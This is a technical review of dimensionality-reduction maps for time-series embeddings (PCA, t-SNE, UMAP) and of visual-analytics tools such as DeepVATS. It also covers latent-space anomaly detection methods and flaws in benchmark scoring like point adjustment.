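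In *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020) measured how closely distances on the map followed distances in the data. Over ten datasets, with one map fitted to each whole dataset, the average correlation was 0.78 for PCA, 0.66 for t-SNE and 0.61 for UMAP. By this measure, PCA is the best of the three for judging how different two windows are.

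### Combining the methods

Many analysts run PCA before t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it to reduce all their data to 30 dimensions, to speed up the distance calculations and remove some noise. But PCA may discard a small difference that matters. If we had reduced the five windows to two dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE, C and D would have become the same point, and t-SNE could not have separated them. McInnes and colleagues recommend running UMAP on the full data where possible, and report that PCA destroyed much of the structure in one collection of photographs of rotating objects.

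UMAP can also run before PCA. It can reduce 128 numbers to, say, ten, and PCA can then pick the two directions in which those ten vary most. The final axes are directions in UMAP's layout, so they lack the meaning PCA's axes normally have, and both steps can lose information. If UMAP has already produced two dimensions, PCA only shifts and rotates the picture, and may mirror it, so that the direction of greatest spread is horizontal. This makes two maps easier to compare by eye and leaves all distances unchanged.

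### Placing new windows on an existing map

An analyst who monitors a car park will want to add today's windows to yesterday's map. With PCA this takes one multiplication by the old W, and the old dots stay where they are. But W was fitted only to the old data. Suppose we fit the map to A, B, C and D, and E arrives later. The map shows the second and third coordinates, which are both 0 for E, so the most unusual window appears in the centre, among the ordinary ones.

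To place a new point, UMAP's software finds its nearest neighbours among the existing points, starts it at a weighted average of their positions on the map, and adjusts it while the existing points stay fixed. Standard t-SNE produces positions but no formula for placing further points, so the usual programs have to fit the whole map again. Poličar and colleagues' library avoids this by fixing the existing points and optimising only the new ones. It also strengthens the attraction by half, because the existing points cannot move to make room.

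In both t-SNE and UMAP, a new point's links depend on its relative distances to the old points. A fault that has never occurred before will therefore appear near the old windows that differ from it least, and may look like one of them.

### How much a map moves over time

Refitting the map avoids outdated axes, but the dots can then move even if the data have not changed. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016), in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, demonstrated this with 100 identical copies of one dataset, treated as 100 time steps. They started each t-SNE map from the previous step's map, which should keep the maps alike. The dots still moved noticeably between steps 1 and 50 because t-SNE had not finished arranging them. An analyst could easily have mistaken this movement for a gradual change in the data.

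Their remedy, *dynamic t-SNE*, fits all the maps together and adds a penalty for movement to the usual cost:

(λ/2N) Σ ‖y_i[t] − y_i[t+1]‖², summed over all N points and all steps.

Here λ is a setting, not an eigenvalue. The test used ten clusters that only tighten over ten steps. With λ = 0 the clusters jumped around the plot, and with λ = 0.1 they stayed in place. Setting λ too high would also suppress real movement.

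Vernier and colleagues ran a broader test on their ten datasets, which include football statistics and sound recordings. Each dataset follows the same items through at least ten time steps. For each item, they compared how much its data changed between two steps with how far its dot moved. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means that larger changes always produce larger moves and 0 means no relationship.

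| Method | One map fitted to all time steps | New map fitted at each step |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| t-SNE | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| UMAP | 0.32 | 0.09 |

When t-SNE was rerun from scratch at each step, the points moved in ways unrelated to the data. Vernier and colleagues attribute this to its random starting positions, and suggest the same cause for UMAP. PCA is not random, but its map can flip when the second direction overtakes the first in variance explained, or rotate when the directions themselves change. An autoencoder with a two-dimensional bottleneck did as well as PCA fitted once, because a trained encoder always maps the same input to the same point.

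The first column corresponds to a single map of all the windows in a recording, and the second to a map that someone refits every morning. None of the ten datasets consisted of overlapping windows, so the size of the effect could differ for such data.

Dynamic t-SNE scored 0.19, below ordinary t-SNE fitted once. Vernier and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings, and on two datasets it captured no structure. Part of the low score may also come from the measure, which gives higher scores when points on the map move in proportion to the change in the data. Rauber and colleagues had rejected such a rule because a t-SNE map is only meant to show relative positions, and these stay the same if all the points shift together.

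McInnes and colleagues ranked t-SNE and UMAP differently. They fitted maps to samples drawn from a million cell measurements and compared each with the map of the full data, after shifting, scaling and rotating one to match the other. UMAP's maps of 5% samples were closer to its full map than t-SNE's maps of any sample size were to t-SNE's full map. This test measures whether two fits agree, whereas Vernier and colleagues' scores measure whether movement within a single map reflects the data. The test is therefore more relevant to an analyst who refits often, and the scores to one who reads paths on a finished map.

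*Guided Stable Dynamic Projections* (Vernier, Comba and Telea, 2021) combined t-SNE with PCA by pulling each dot towards its place on a PCA map of all the time steps. Among 13 methods on the same ten datasets, this one preserved distances best and came third for stability. Only methods that refit or continue the map at each step kept neighbours together better, and those were much less stable. The best pull strength varied between datasets. The method also needs the PCA directions for the whole period in advance, so someone monitoring a live sensor would have to use directions from past data, which is how E ended up in the middle of the map.

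## The tools analysts use and how their plots are read

A point on a projection doesn't show when its readings were taken or what shape they form, so an analyst needs software that links the point to those readings. The usual solution is *linked views*, in which a projection and a line chart appear together and selecting data in one highlights the same data in the other. DeepVATS took this design from TimeCluster, an earlier time-series tool, and took the idea of exploring a latent space interactively from general embedding viewers.

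### General embedding viewers

Google's Embedding Projector dates from 2016 and spread through TensorBoard, the dashboard of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The user loads a table of embeddings, chooses PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, and zooms, pans and inspects the neighbours of individual points. In plots of word embeddings, words with similar meanings appear together. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues call the Projector a direct inspiration for DeepVATS.

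Newer viewers can display millions of points and more information about each. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source viewer from Apple and demonstrates it on 196,630 wine reviews. The viewer embeds the text of each review, projects the embeddings with UMAP, groups nearby points and labels the groups. Charts beside the map show the country, price and score of the wines. Selecting the United States, France and Italy on the country chart highlights 140,732 reviews on the map, and clicking an outlier opens its text. On an Apple M1 Pro computer, the viewer redraws 4 million points 60 times a second.

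Two of Embedding Atlas's developers compared it with five other viewers, including the Embedding Projector, on eight features, and none of the others had all eight. The comparison favours Embedding Atlas, because another viewer got only partial credit if its version of a feature did less than Embedding Atlas's. The developers measured drawing speed but left a user study for later.

Embedding Atlas computes embeddings only for text and images. To use it on Vilanova's car park data, an analyst would have to encode and project the windows elsewhere, then load the coordinates. Its built-in charts are bar charts, histograms, heat maps and box plots, and none of its eight features joins successive points with a line. The tools for time series add a line chart and lines between successive points.

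### TimeCluster, Peax and DeepVATS

TimeCluster puts a line chart of the whole series above a *connected scatter plot*, a projection in which lines join the points of successive windows. The points are partly transparent, so crowded areas look darker. Sliders change the window length and the stride, and clicking a point plots the readings in its window. The user can hide the lines or trace the path from one cluster to the next.

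TimeCluster can also search by example. The user drags a box over a stretch of the line chart and sets a threshold. In both views, the program colours every window whose Euclidean distance from the example is within the threshold. At a threshold of zero, only identical windows match.

Peax, another tool built on a convolutional autoencoder, relies more on search. The user searches for a pattern and marks which results are right, and the program uses those answers to improve the next results, a procedure called active learning. Peax also displays its latent space, but Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues consider the feedback its main strength.

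DeepVATS keeps TimeCluster's two views, with the projection on top, and adds a control panel where the user chooses the dataset, encoder, window length, stride and projection method. If the encoder was trained on a range of window lengths, the window-length slider covers that range. Otherwise it runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times the training length.

With windows of 48 readings and a stride of 4, the map of Vilanova's three months has 1,081 dots. Dragging a box around some dots shades their windows on the line chart, and selecting 6 January on the line chart highlights its dots. If the series has several variables, analysts can hide individual ones on the chart.

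A later version adds controls, including sliders for UMAP's *n_neighbors* and *min_dist*. It can also colour clusters found by HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. HDBSCAN works on the two-dimensional map, so if the projection has split a group of embeddings or merged separate groups, the colours will repeat the error.

### Very long recordings

In *Exploring Scalability in Large-Scale Time Series in DeepVATS framework*, Santamaria-Valenzuela, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Camacho (2024) timed the later version on a year of solar power output, with 7.4 million readings taken four seconds apart. They also made shorter series by keeping as few as one reading in 150. Drawing each plot took about 5 seconds for 49,315 readings, about 21 seconds for 493,149 and nearly four minutes for the full series, which could crash the program. They noticed the slowdown at the second-largest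 size, which they list as 3.7 million readings, although keeping every fifth reading, as they describe, would leave only 1.5 million.

Much of the delay came from the program's design. At every size, the program spent more than half of the computing time for the plots on steps it repeated needlessly. Ren and colleagues' viewer draws more than 10 million points 25 times a second, so the number of points alone is not the obstacle.

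The DeepVATS developers limited the line chart to 10,000 time steps to prevent crashes. At one reading every four seconds, that covers about 11 hours. If an analyst selects a cluster whose windows are spread over the whole year, they cannot see them all at once and have to move through the recording with a time selector.

The fast version of UMAP, which runs on a graphics processor, had a known fault that made its maps unstable and its clusters poor, while the slower version took too long for interactive use. Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues suggested running UMAP and then PCA, and later adopted that order. An analyst may therefore find no clusters because of the software fault.

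### Loops and the lines that cross them

On a connected scatter plot, time determines only the order in which lines join the dots. Hinterreiter, Steinparz and colleagues (2020) explain this in *Projection Path Explorer* for a family of such plots, which they use to follow chess games and solutions of Rubik's cube. Two dots that are close together on the plot can be months apart in the recording. If the stride is constant, every line covers the same amount of time, so a long line suggests that the embedding changed a great deal in one step.

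Hinterreiter and colleagues list cycles, transitions and oscillations among the patterns that earlier researchers found in these plots. In a cycle the path returns to where it began, in a transition it moves to a new region, and in an oscillation it goes back and forth. The path at Vilanova would oscillate if each dot were one calendar day and the path moved between working days and weekends.

Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues show a daily cycle in hourly data from Piazza Vanvitelli, one of six streets in a parking dataset from Caserta and Naples in Italy. Each reading is the share of the street's parking spaces in use. UMAP plots 19-hour windows, taken every four hours, as dots that form an ellipse. A window that starts at eight on Tuesday morning resembles one that starts at eight on Wednesday morning, so the path returns to roughly the same place after six steps, or one day. When the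 developers selected the lower right of the ellipse, the line chart highlighted the daytime hours. Some other groups along the ellipse contained weekdays, and others contained weekends and some holidays.

Several lines leave the ellipse and cut across the middle. The windows at their ends each include at least an hour of 25 December or 1 January, and the line chart shows that occupancy differed on those days from the days around them. At this length and stride, ten or eleven successive windows overlap 25 December, so the analyst needs the line chart to find which hours were unusual.

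Other holidays did not stand out because their windows were in the same group as the weekends. A dot away from the ellipse therefore indicates a window with an unusual shape, not an ordinary shape on the wrong date, such as Epiphany at Vilanova.

The developers also tested whether an encoder can reveal a disturbance absent from its training data. They made an artificial 20-day series with one disturbed hour near the end, trained the encoder on the first 80% and mapped the rest. A group of dots left the main path, and their windows contained the disturbance. If the series had a reading every 20 minutes, the map had 86 dots and the disturbed hour affected about a dozen of them. The number of unusual dots therefore does not show how long an event lasted.

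### Separate clusters and change points

Another artificial series, S1, consists of four consecutive segments. Each is a sum of sine waves with periods from two hours to a week, plus noise, and the amplitudes of the waves differ between segments. With windows of 54 steps (18 hours) and a stride of 2, the map shows three loops with lines between them. The second and fourth segments each have their own loop, and the first and third share one.

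The first and third segments share a loop because their waves with periods under a day are the same. The weekly wave is twice as strong in the third segment, but an 18-hour window covers only about a tenth of a week, so the weekly wave does little more than raise or lower the readings in it. The shared loop is reasonable if the analyst cares about daily behaviour, but someone who counts loops would conclude that the series has three parts. The fourth part is visible only in the line chart, where selecting this loop highlights two separate stretches.

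A line between two loops marks a *change point*, a time when the series changes from one kind of behaviour to another. The windows at the ends of the line contain the change but locate it only to within about one window length, so a shorter window gives a more precise time. The same reading worked on a real recording of arterial blood pressure from a volunteer on a tilting table. The map had two groups with one line between them, which corresponded to the moment when the table tilted upright.

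Analysts can check such a reading with the window slider. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues redrew the S1 map with window lengths from 36 to 72, the range on which they had trained the encoder, and the three blocks were visible every time. They then trained three encoders with fixed windows of 32, 54 and 72 steps, and kept the one for 72, which gave the most useful maps. When they changed its window length, the clusters were less clear, and at 64 the map was confusing. They attribute the difference to the first encoder's training with variable lengths, but the strides also differed, 2 for the first encoder and 4 for the second, which may explain part of it.

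### Trends and similarity matrices

DeepVATS did much worse on trends. The artificial series S3 combines daily and shorter cycles with a steady rise. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues expected the dots to trace this rise, but they followed a curve resembling a parabola. On close inspection, the path still made loops, whose centre moved as the series went on. The map therefore contained the trend, but an analyst who did not know about it could easily have missed it.

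The real example was a decade of weekly Google searches for Kohl's, an American retail chain. Searches grow over the years and peak before the end-of-year holidays, and the peaks grow too. The dots fell roughly along a line, which looks like a trend, but neighbouring dots did not come from one continuous stretch of the series, and the windows containing peaks did not form a group. The developers conclude that the tool, in that form, gives no valuable insight into trends.

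Part of the difficulty may be the number of windows. Ten years of weekly readings give only about 250 windows of 12 weeks at a stride of 2. S3 gives 155 if it has a reading every 20 minutes. Both maps use UMAP, which McInnes and colleagues advise using with care on fewer than 500 points.

Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues report that they have since added similarity-matrix plots to DeepVATS, and that these greatly improve the detection of trends in series with one variable. The program measures the distance between every pair of windows and draws the results as a square grid, with time on both axes and each cell coloured by how similar its two windows are. The method needs neither a neural network nor a projection, so the analyst can view the grid while the encoder is still training.

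For Vilanova's 91 calendar days, the grid would have 91 × 91 cells. If dark means similar, the row for Monday 6 January would be dark where it meets weekends and pale where it meets working days. The rows are in calendar order, unlike the dots on a projection, so the holiday would appear as a break in the regular weekly pattern. If the distance takes the level of the readings into account, a rising trend would make cells paler the further they are from the diagonal, because the two windows they compare are further apart in time.

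The number of cells grows with the square of the number of windows. Vilanova's 4,321 one-day windows at stride 1 would need 18.7 million cells, and the solar series would need about 55 trillion. *Introducing Mplots* calls the time and memory these grids need a severe weakness, and presents ways to compute them for much longer series.

### A pattern hidden in two of three variables

Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues compared DeepVATS with other methods on only one dataset, M-Toy. It comes from stumpy, a software library for finding patterns in time series, and has three variables. A *motif*, or recurring pattern, appears twice in the first two. The third is there to mislead the search and is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step.

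The DeepVATS map had two long lines with no dots along them, and the windows at their ends contained the two occurrences of the motif. The developers then replaced the encoder with TimeCluster's and kept the window length, the stride and UMAP. The resulting map had one obvious irregularity, but it corresponded to a different part of the series.

They also tried multidimensional scaling, which places points so that distances on the page match distances in the data as closely as possible. They applied it to the raw windows, without a neural network, and found only a small cluster unrelated to the motif. The distance they used adds up the differences in all three variables, so the random-walk variable may have hidden the similarity in the other two.

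The developers attribute DeepVATS's success to masked training and windows of varying length. Varying the window length cannot explain its success on M-Toy, because they trained that encoder on windows of exactly 30 steps. Masking may explain it, but the DeepVATS and TimeCluster encoders also differ in their layers and embedding size (128 numbers against 60). Training the DeepVATS network without masks, or TimeCluster's with them, would have separated the effect of masking from that of the other differences.

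The two long lines also make it harder to state a general rule for reading these plots. Long lines led to unusual days in the parking data, marked changes of behaviour in S1, and led to a pattern that occurs twice in M-Toy. By the logic of the parking map, windows that contain the same pattern should lie close together, but in M-Toy the pattern was noticeable because the path jumped. An analyst who did not already know about the pattern would have seen two jumps and needed the line chart to find out what they meant.

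### How well the examples support the tool

All these results come from the developers, who built the artificial series to contain the feature they wanted to find and chose real series for which expert knowledge already existed. This is a sensible first test, since a map of unknown data can't be judged right or wrong. But the developers also chose the settings and judged the maps, knowing what they were looking for.

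The settings differ from series to series:

| Series | Window lengths in training | Window length for the map | Stride for the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 8 to 24 | 19 | 4 |
| S1 | 36 to 72 | 54 | 2 |
| S3 | 32 to 96 | 50 | 9 |
| Kohl's | 6 to 12 | 12 | 2 |
| M-Toy | 30 | 30 | 5 |

Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues report finding the S1 settings by exploring with the tool. The sliders allow 1,998 combinations of window length and stride for S1, and 272 for the parking data, before the analyst changes the projection method. With so many maps, an analyst who knows the answer may find one that shows it even if most do not. The test with 36 to 72 steps is good evidence that this did not happen with S1, though it covers only one stride. There is no similar test for the parking and M-Toy results.

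The developers also did not count how many dots away from the main path were ordinary, or how many anomalies stayed on it. The maps revealed all three disturbances planted in their artificial series, but a tool that revealed only 37% of such disturbances would still have a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. The disturbances were also large. In the series with one disturbed hour, the developers made one of the waves ten times as strong.

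Findings that the line chart confirms, such as the unusual occupancy on 25 December, still stand. It is unclear how often the map would help with a new recording, where nobody knows what to look for. To estimate this, someone would have to fix the settings in advance, insert disturbances of different sizes at random, and ask people who do not know the answers to mark what they see. Controlled user studies provide part of this evidence, but the DeepVATS paper reports none.

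TimeCluster includes a stronger check for one of its examples, a recording from a sensor on a cormorant with 173,256 readings of acceleration along three axes. The map had six clusters. The biologists who supplied the data recognised five as known behaviours: flying, swimming on the surface, and the descent, bottom and ascent phases of a dive. The sixth came from the start and end of the recording, when someone was attaching or removing the sensor. The bird also carried a pressure gauge, whose readings were left out of the encoder and the map. Pressure changed during the windows in the descent and ascent clusters, as expected when a bird dives and resurfaces.

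## Scoring anomalies in the latent space without a picture

An analyst who searches a map for anomalies judges by eye which dots lie far from the rest. Most automatic detectors instead compute an *anomaly score*, a number that measures how unusual a window or time step is, and flag everything above a threshold. The score can use every dimension of the embedding as well as information the embedding has lost, so a detector and a map built on the same network can point to different anomalies.

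### Two anomalies in a small autoencoder

Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure how far the counts at two car parks are above or below normal for the time of day, in tens of cars. The two usually rise and fall together, so ordinary points lie along the diagonal, within 3 units of the origin. A linear autoencoder with one number in its bottleneck learns to keep the direction (1, 1)/√2. It computes

z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and x̂ = (z/√2, z/√2),

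which replaces both values with their average. The table gives the reconstruction error as a straight-line distance.

| What happened | Input | Latent position z | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary busy day | (2, 2) | 2.83 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 100 extra cars at each car park | (10, 10) | 14.1 | (10, 10) | 0 |
| Ten drivers switch car parks | (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1.41 |

A plot of z shows (10, 10) far outside the ordinary range of −3 to 3, but (1, −1) in the middle of it. The reconstruction error detects (1, −1) but not (10, 10). A better projection would not separate (1, −1) from (0, 0), because they have the same embedding.

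Widening the bottleneck to two numbers would let the embedding keep the difference between the car parks, and a map could then show both anomalies. But the network could also copy every input exactly, so the reconstruction error would always be zero.

Large networks can also reconstruct anomalies too well. In *VAN-AD*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave time series drawn as heat maps to an autoencoder pre-trained on photographs. It reconstructed some anomalous stretches nearly as well as normal ones.

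Reconstruction error can also miss small anomalies because large values can produce larger errors. In *Explainable Time Series Anomaly Detection Using Masked Latent Generative Modeling*, Lee, Malacarne and Aune (2023) point out that errors tend to be largest where the values are largest, because peaks are hard to predict. If a network is off by 10% at midday, when Vilanova has 150 cars, the error is 15 cars. Ten unexplained cars at three in the morning would give a smaller error.

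### Distance to normal embeddings

A detector can also measure how far an embedding is from its nearest neighbour among normal embeddings. In the example, (10, 10) is at least 11.1 from any ordinary embedding and (1, −1) is at distance 0. The distances between the raw points are at least 11.1 and 1.41, so here both anomalies can be detected without a network. The *matrix profile*, a classical method, compares raw windows in this way to find the one whose nearest match elsewhere in the series is furthest away.

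Nearest-neighbour scores fail when anomalies come in groups. If the same fault occurs twice, each occurrence is the other's near neighbour and both look normal. Using the distance to the k-th neighbour helps only if k is larger than the group.

*Finding Time Series Anomalies using Granular-ball Vector Data Description* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) replaces individual neighbours with the centres of dense regions. Its detector, GBOC, divides the n training embeddings into about √n clusters and keeps splitting each one in two as long as the resulting clusters are tighter. It then discards clusters with unusually large radii. A new window's score is its distance to the nearest remaining centre. Training also pulls embeddings towards these centres.

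Shen and colleagues flag scores more than three standard deviations above the mean score in the evaluation data. At most 10% of any set of numbers can be that far above its mean, so this rule will miss some anomalies if they take up more than a tenth of the recording.

### Density under a fitted mixture

*TimeAutoML* (Jiao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses both latent position and reconstruction error. It appends the error to the embedding and scores the combined vector y. The two anomalies in the example become (14.1, 0) and (0, 1.41), and neither looks like an ordinary point any more.

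They then fit a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of H bell-shaped clouds, to the combined lists. Each cloud h has a weight φ_h, a centre μ_h and a covariance matrix Σ_h that describes its width and shape. The anomaly score, which they call the energy, is

E(y) = −log Σ φ_h · exp(−½ (y − μ_h)ᵀ Σ_h⁻¹ (y − μ_h)) / √|2πΣ_h|, summed over h = 1, …, H.

The sum is the density of the mixture at y, so a point with low density has high energy. Suppose one cloud fits the ordinary days. Its latent positions are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and its errors are centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary day 3 units from the centre has an energy 2 higher than the centre itself. The energy is 45 higher for (10, 10) and 86 higher for (1, −1), so one threshold separates both from the ordinary days.

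Jiao and colleagues report the best AUC on 78 of 85 datasets from an archive built for classification. AUC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item. On ECG200, a set of heartbeats, their method's AUC was 0.97, against 0.84 for the next best. However, their software chooses the network's design and settings by maximising AUC, which requires labelled anomalies, so an engineer without labels could not run that search.

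Chen and colleagues also combine reconstruction with density, but they replace the mixture with a *normalising flow*, a network that learns to transform complicated data into a simple bell curve and can therefore calculate the data's density. On PUMP, one of their nine datasets, adding the flow raised the detector's VUS-PR, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, from 0.142 to 0.538. Using a Gaussian mixture instead raised it only to 0.218. On CalIt2, another dataset, the flow raised VUS-PR only from 0.412 to 0.414.

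### The likelihood of discrete codes

Lee and colleagues' detector, TimeVQVAE-AD, scores a window by how predictable its parts are. It splits the window into frequency bands, which gives a grid of time against frequency. An encoder turns this grid into a smaller grid of vectors. The detector then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, so that each cell holds a *code*, the number of its entry in the list. A transformer learns to predict hidden codes from visible ones, much as the DeepVATS network learns to predict hidden readings.

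To score a stretch of time, the program hides its codes in every frequency band and computes

a = −log p(s | s_M),

where s is the true codes and s_M is the grid with that stretch hidden. If the transformer gave the true code a probability of 0.5, the score for that cell is 0.7, and if it gave 0.01, the score is 4.6. The hidden stretch slides along the window, and the program repeats this with stretches of several lengths and adds the results. A small deviation can score highly if its codes are rare, even though the reconstruction error would be tiny.

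The encoder keeps the frequency bands separate, so the analyst can see which band is unusual. A high score in a low-frequency band suggests a drift or a shift in level, while one in a high-frequency band suggests noise or a spike.

The same transformer can produce a likely normal version of the window. The program hides the codes of the flagged stretch, draws new ones from the transformer's predictions and decodes them into a curve. For the stuck counter at Vilanova, the curve would ideally show the usual rise and fall of a working day. It shows what the model predicted, but not what caused the anomaly.

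What counts as normal also depends on the length of the window. Lee and colleagues use windows two periods long. With a period of one day, a window covering Epiphany, which fell on a Monday, and the following Tuesday looks like a Sunday and a Monday, so the detector would probably miss the holiday. With a period of one week, the window would also include the normal weekend before the low Monday, so the detector could flag it.

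Lee and colleagues tested TimeVQVAE-AD on the UCR anomaly archive, 250 series made for testing detectors. For each series, a detector names one location, which counts as correct if it is within 100 steps of the anomaly. TimeVQVAE-AD was right on 70.8% of the series, the matrix profile on 51.2% and a convolutional autoencoder on 35.2%. DAGMM, an earlier detector that fits a Gaussian mixture to an autoencoder's embeddings, was right on 6.1%. With five guesses per series, the gap between TimeVQVAE-AD and the matrix profile narrowed, with scores of 82.4% and 74.4%.

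### Why older results looked better than they were

For years, many papers used a lenient scoring rule called *point adjustment*. If a detector flags at least one step of an anomalous stretch, the rule counts every step in the stretch as detected. Results are usually reported as F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags). In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series*, the adjustment raises the F1 of one set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

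Even random guessing does well under this rule. Suppose a recording of 10,000 steps contains five anomalies of 100 steps each, and a program flags 5% of all steps at random. Its ordinary F1 is about 0.05. But each anomaly has a 99.4% chance of being flagged at least once, so point adjustment raises F1 to about 0.68. In the experiments of *Position* (2024), random predictions scored higher than real detectors on point-adjusted F1 in almost all comparisons.

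The datasets had problems too. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists wrong labels, trivially easy anomalies, unrealistically many anomalies, and anomalies that tend to come near the end of a recording. It names six widely used datasets with such flaws, including SMD (server machines), SMAP and MSL (NASA spacecraft). Lee and colleagues describe the effect on TranAD, a transformer-based detector. Its developers reported F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.89 on two older datasets, but it located fewer than one in five anomalies in the UCR archive.

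Liu and Paparrizos responded with the TSB-AD benchmark in 2024. Its evaluation set has 350 univariate and 180 multivariate series from 40 datasets, with separate series for tuning. According to *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a detector based on embeddings of short patches, the benchmark's own comparison covers 40 methods, 25 of them statistical or classical machine learning. The main measure is VUS-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over different tolerances for alarms slightly before or after an anomaly. Random scoring gets a VUS-PR roughly equal to the share of anomalous steps, so even 0.2 can be far better than chance when anomalies are rare.

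The replacement measures seem to be an improvement. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) stress-tested them on six benchmarks and found that none of them could be gamed with a single honest run. Reporting the best of several runs did inflate scores, though less for measures based on precision and recall than for those based on the false-alarm rate. Older measures remain a problem. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that some measures separate real detectors from random guessing up to ten times better than others, and that point-adjusted F-scores were among the weak ones.

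*Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* reports that four TSB-AD datasets, NAB, WSD, YAHOO and Stock, still have quality problems. GBOC's largest leads over classical methods are on two of these, YAHOO (0.991) and WSD (0.963). On IOPS, another collection of web-service data, it scores 0.604.

Scoring each variable of a multivariate series separately can also hide anomalies. The autoencoder detector in *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) does this and averages the scores, following a TSB-AD convention. In the car park example, ordinary values of x₁ and x₂ go up to 2.1, so a detector that scores them separately does not flag (1, −1).

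### Simple methods against deep ones

With fairer measures, simple methods often match deep ones. In *Position*, PCA reconstruction error had a higher ordinary F1 than every complicated detector on all the datasets. PCA is a linear autoencoder, so this is the same error as in the example at the start of this section, but with more variables. Scoring by distance to the nearest neighbour often came close to the best methods. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, even the absolute value of the input, used directly as the score, detected anomalies well.

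More recent comparisons show a lead for some new deep methods, but not for deep methods in general. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing*, averaged VUS-PR over nine datasets, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | How it works | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | Compares the density around a point with that around its neighbours | 23.2 |
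| Isolation forest | Counts how many random splits it takes to isolate a point | 18.7 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Deep network | 12.5 |
| TranAD | Deep network | 22.5 |
| USAD | Deep autoencoder | 25.9 |
| CAPS | Deep network trained on simulated anomalies | 46.8 |

CAPS is Gao and colleagues' own method, and their controls suggest that its lead comes largely from the training task. The same type of network scored 24.0 when trained as an autoencoder and 33.9 when trained to classify simple artificial anomalies. CAPS, which generates artificial anomalies to fit each normal window, scored 46.8.

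The scores of simple methods also vary a great deal between datasets. In Shen and colleagues' tables, a nearest-neighbour detector scores 0.766 on SMD and 0.011 on WSD. PCA scores 0.416 on SVDB, a set of multivariate heart recordings, where GBOC scores 0.248. An engineer with a new recording cannot tell from the averages which method will work, but can run PCA and a nearest-neighbour search with little computation before training a network.

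Pre-trained models now compete with other anomaly detectors. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists a fine-tuned version of MOMENT among the leading foundation models on the univariate TSB-AD leaderboard, and notes that several of its competitors had more supervision because their developers fine-tuned them on the labelled tuning series. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) has a language model write short, readable detectors, so people can inspect how the score is computed.

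All these benchmarks measure whether a detector finds anomalies. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks because they cannot test explanations, as their labels do not identify the affected sensor or the type of anomaly. Those benchmarks also cannot test whether a picture of the latent space reliably shows what the detector has found.

### Projections as figures in detector papers

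Many detector papers nevertheless include a t-SNE or UMAP plot of the latent space. Some present it as evidence that the method separates anomalies from normal data.

Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained *AnomalyBERT*, a transformer, to recognise stretches of data that they had replaced with artificial outliers. They picked three windows containing anomalies from each of three datasets, made t-SNE plots of the raw data and the network's last features, and concluded that the method "separates abnormal data points from normal points well". On SMAP, one of the three datasets, the detector's F1 was 0.457, or 0.914 after point adjustment. A detector has an F1 of about 0.46 if, for example, it finds 46% of the anomalous steps and 54% of its alarms are false.

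The plot and the score can both be right, because the plot shows only three windows, all of which contain anomalies. At the window length that Jeong and colleagues used for SMAP, three windows cover 1.4% of the test data. The plot leaves out the rest of the recording, where normal data may resemble anomalies and cause false alarms.

Jiao and colleagues plotted embeddings of smooth sine curves, with anomalies made by adding noise over a short interval. Because the anomalies lie away from the dense normal region, Jiao and colleagues conclude that they are easy to visualise and interpret. But their method also trains the encoder to recognise curves with noise added at a few time steps, so the plotted anomalies are almost the same kind the encoder was trained on. They also include the reconstruction error in the latent representation, which would make some anomalies visible that would not stand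 out in a map of ordinary embeddings.

Shen and colleagues present t-SNE plots as evidence of GBOC's "robustness and interpretability across domains". In the plots, normal windows form dense, well-separated regions, with anomalies outside them or at their edges. Dense regions are expected because training explicitly pulls embeddings towards cluster centres. The claim of separation also fits poorly with the paper's argument that windows of a time series change smoothly and have no clear boundaries. GBOC's score is a distance in the latent space, and t-SNE does not preserve how far away an outlier is, so the plots cannot show how high a given window would score.

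In *A Classifier-Based Approach to Multi-Class Anomaly Detection Applied to Astronomical Time-Series*, Gupta, Muthukrishna and Lochner (2024) searched for rare events in simulated records of the brightness of stars and galaxies. They trained a network to classify 12 common types of event, removed its last layer and used the resulting 100 outputs as the embedding. They then fitted an isolation forest for each type, scored every embedding rather than a projection of it, and took the lowest of the 12 scores as the anomaly score. Among about 12,100 events, the 2,000 with the highest scores included 46 of the 54 anomalies on average, compared with about 9 in a random selection.

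Gupta and colleagues state that they use UMAP only for visualisation and compute the anomaly scores in the latent space itself. They observe that the anomalous types cluster together in the UMAP plot and separate from the common ones. One of these types, calcium-rich transients, tends to get low anomaly scores because its light curves resemble those of common supernovae. A type can form its own clump in a UMAP plot and still be close to a common type in the latent space, so the plot makes these transients look easier to detect than they are.

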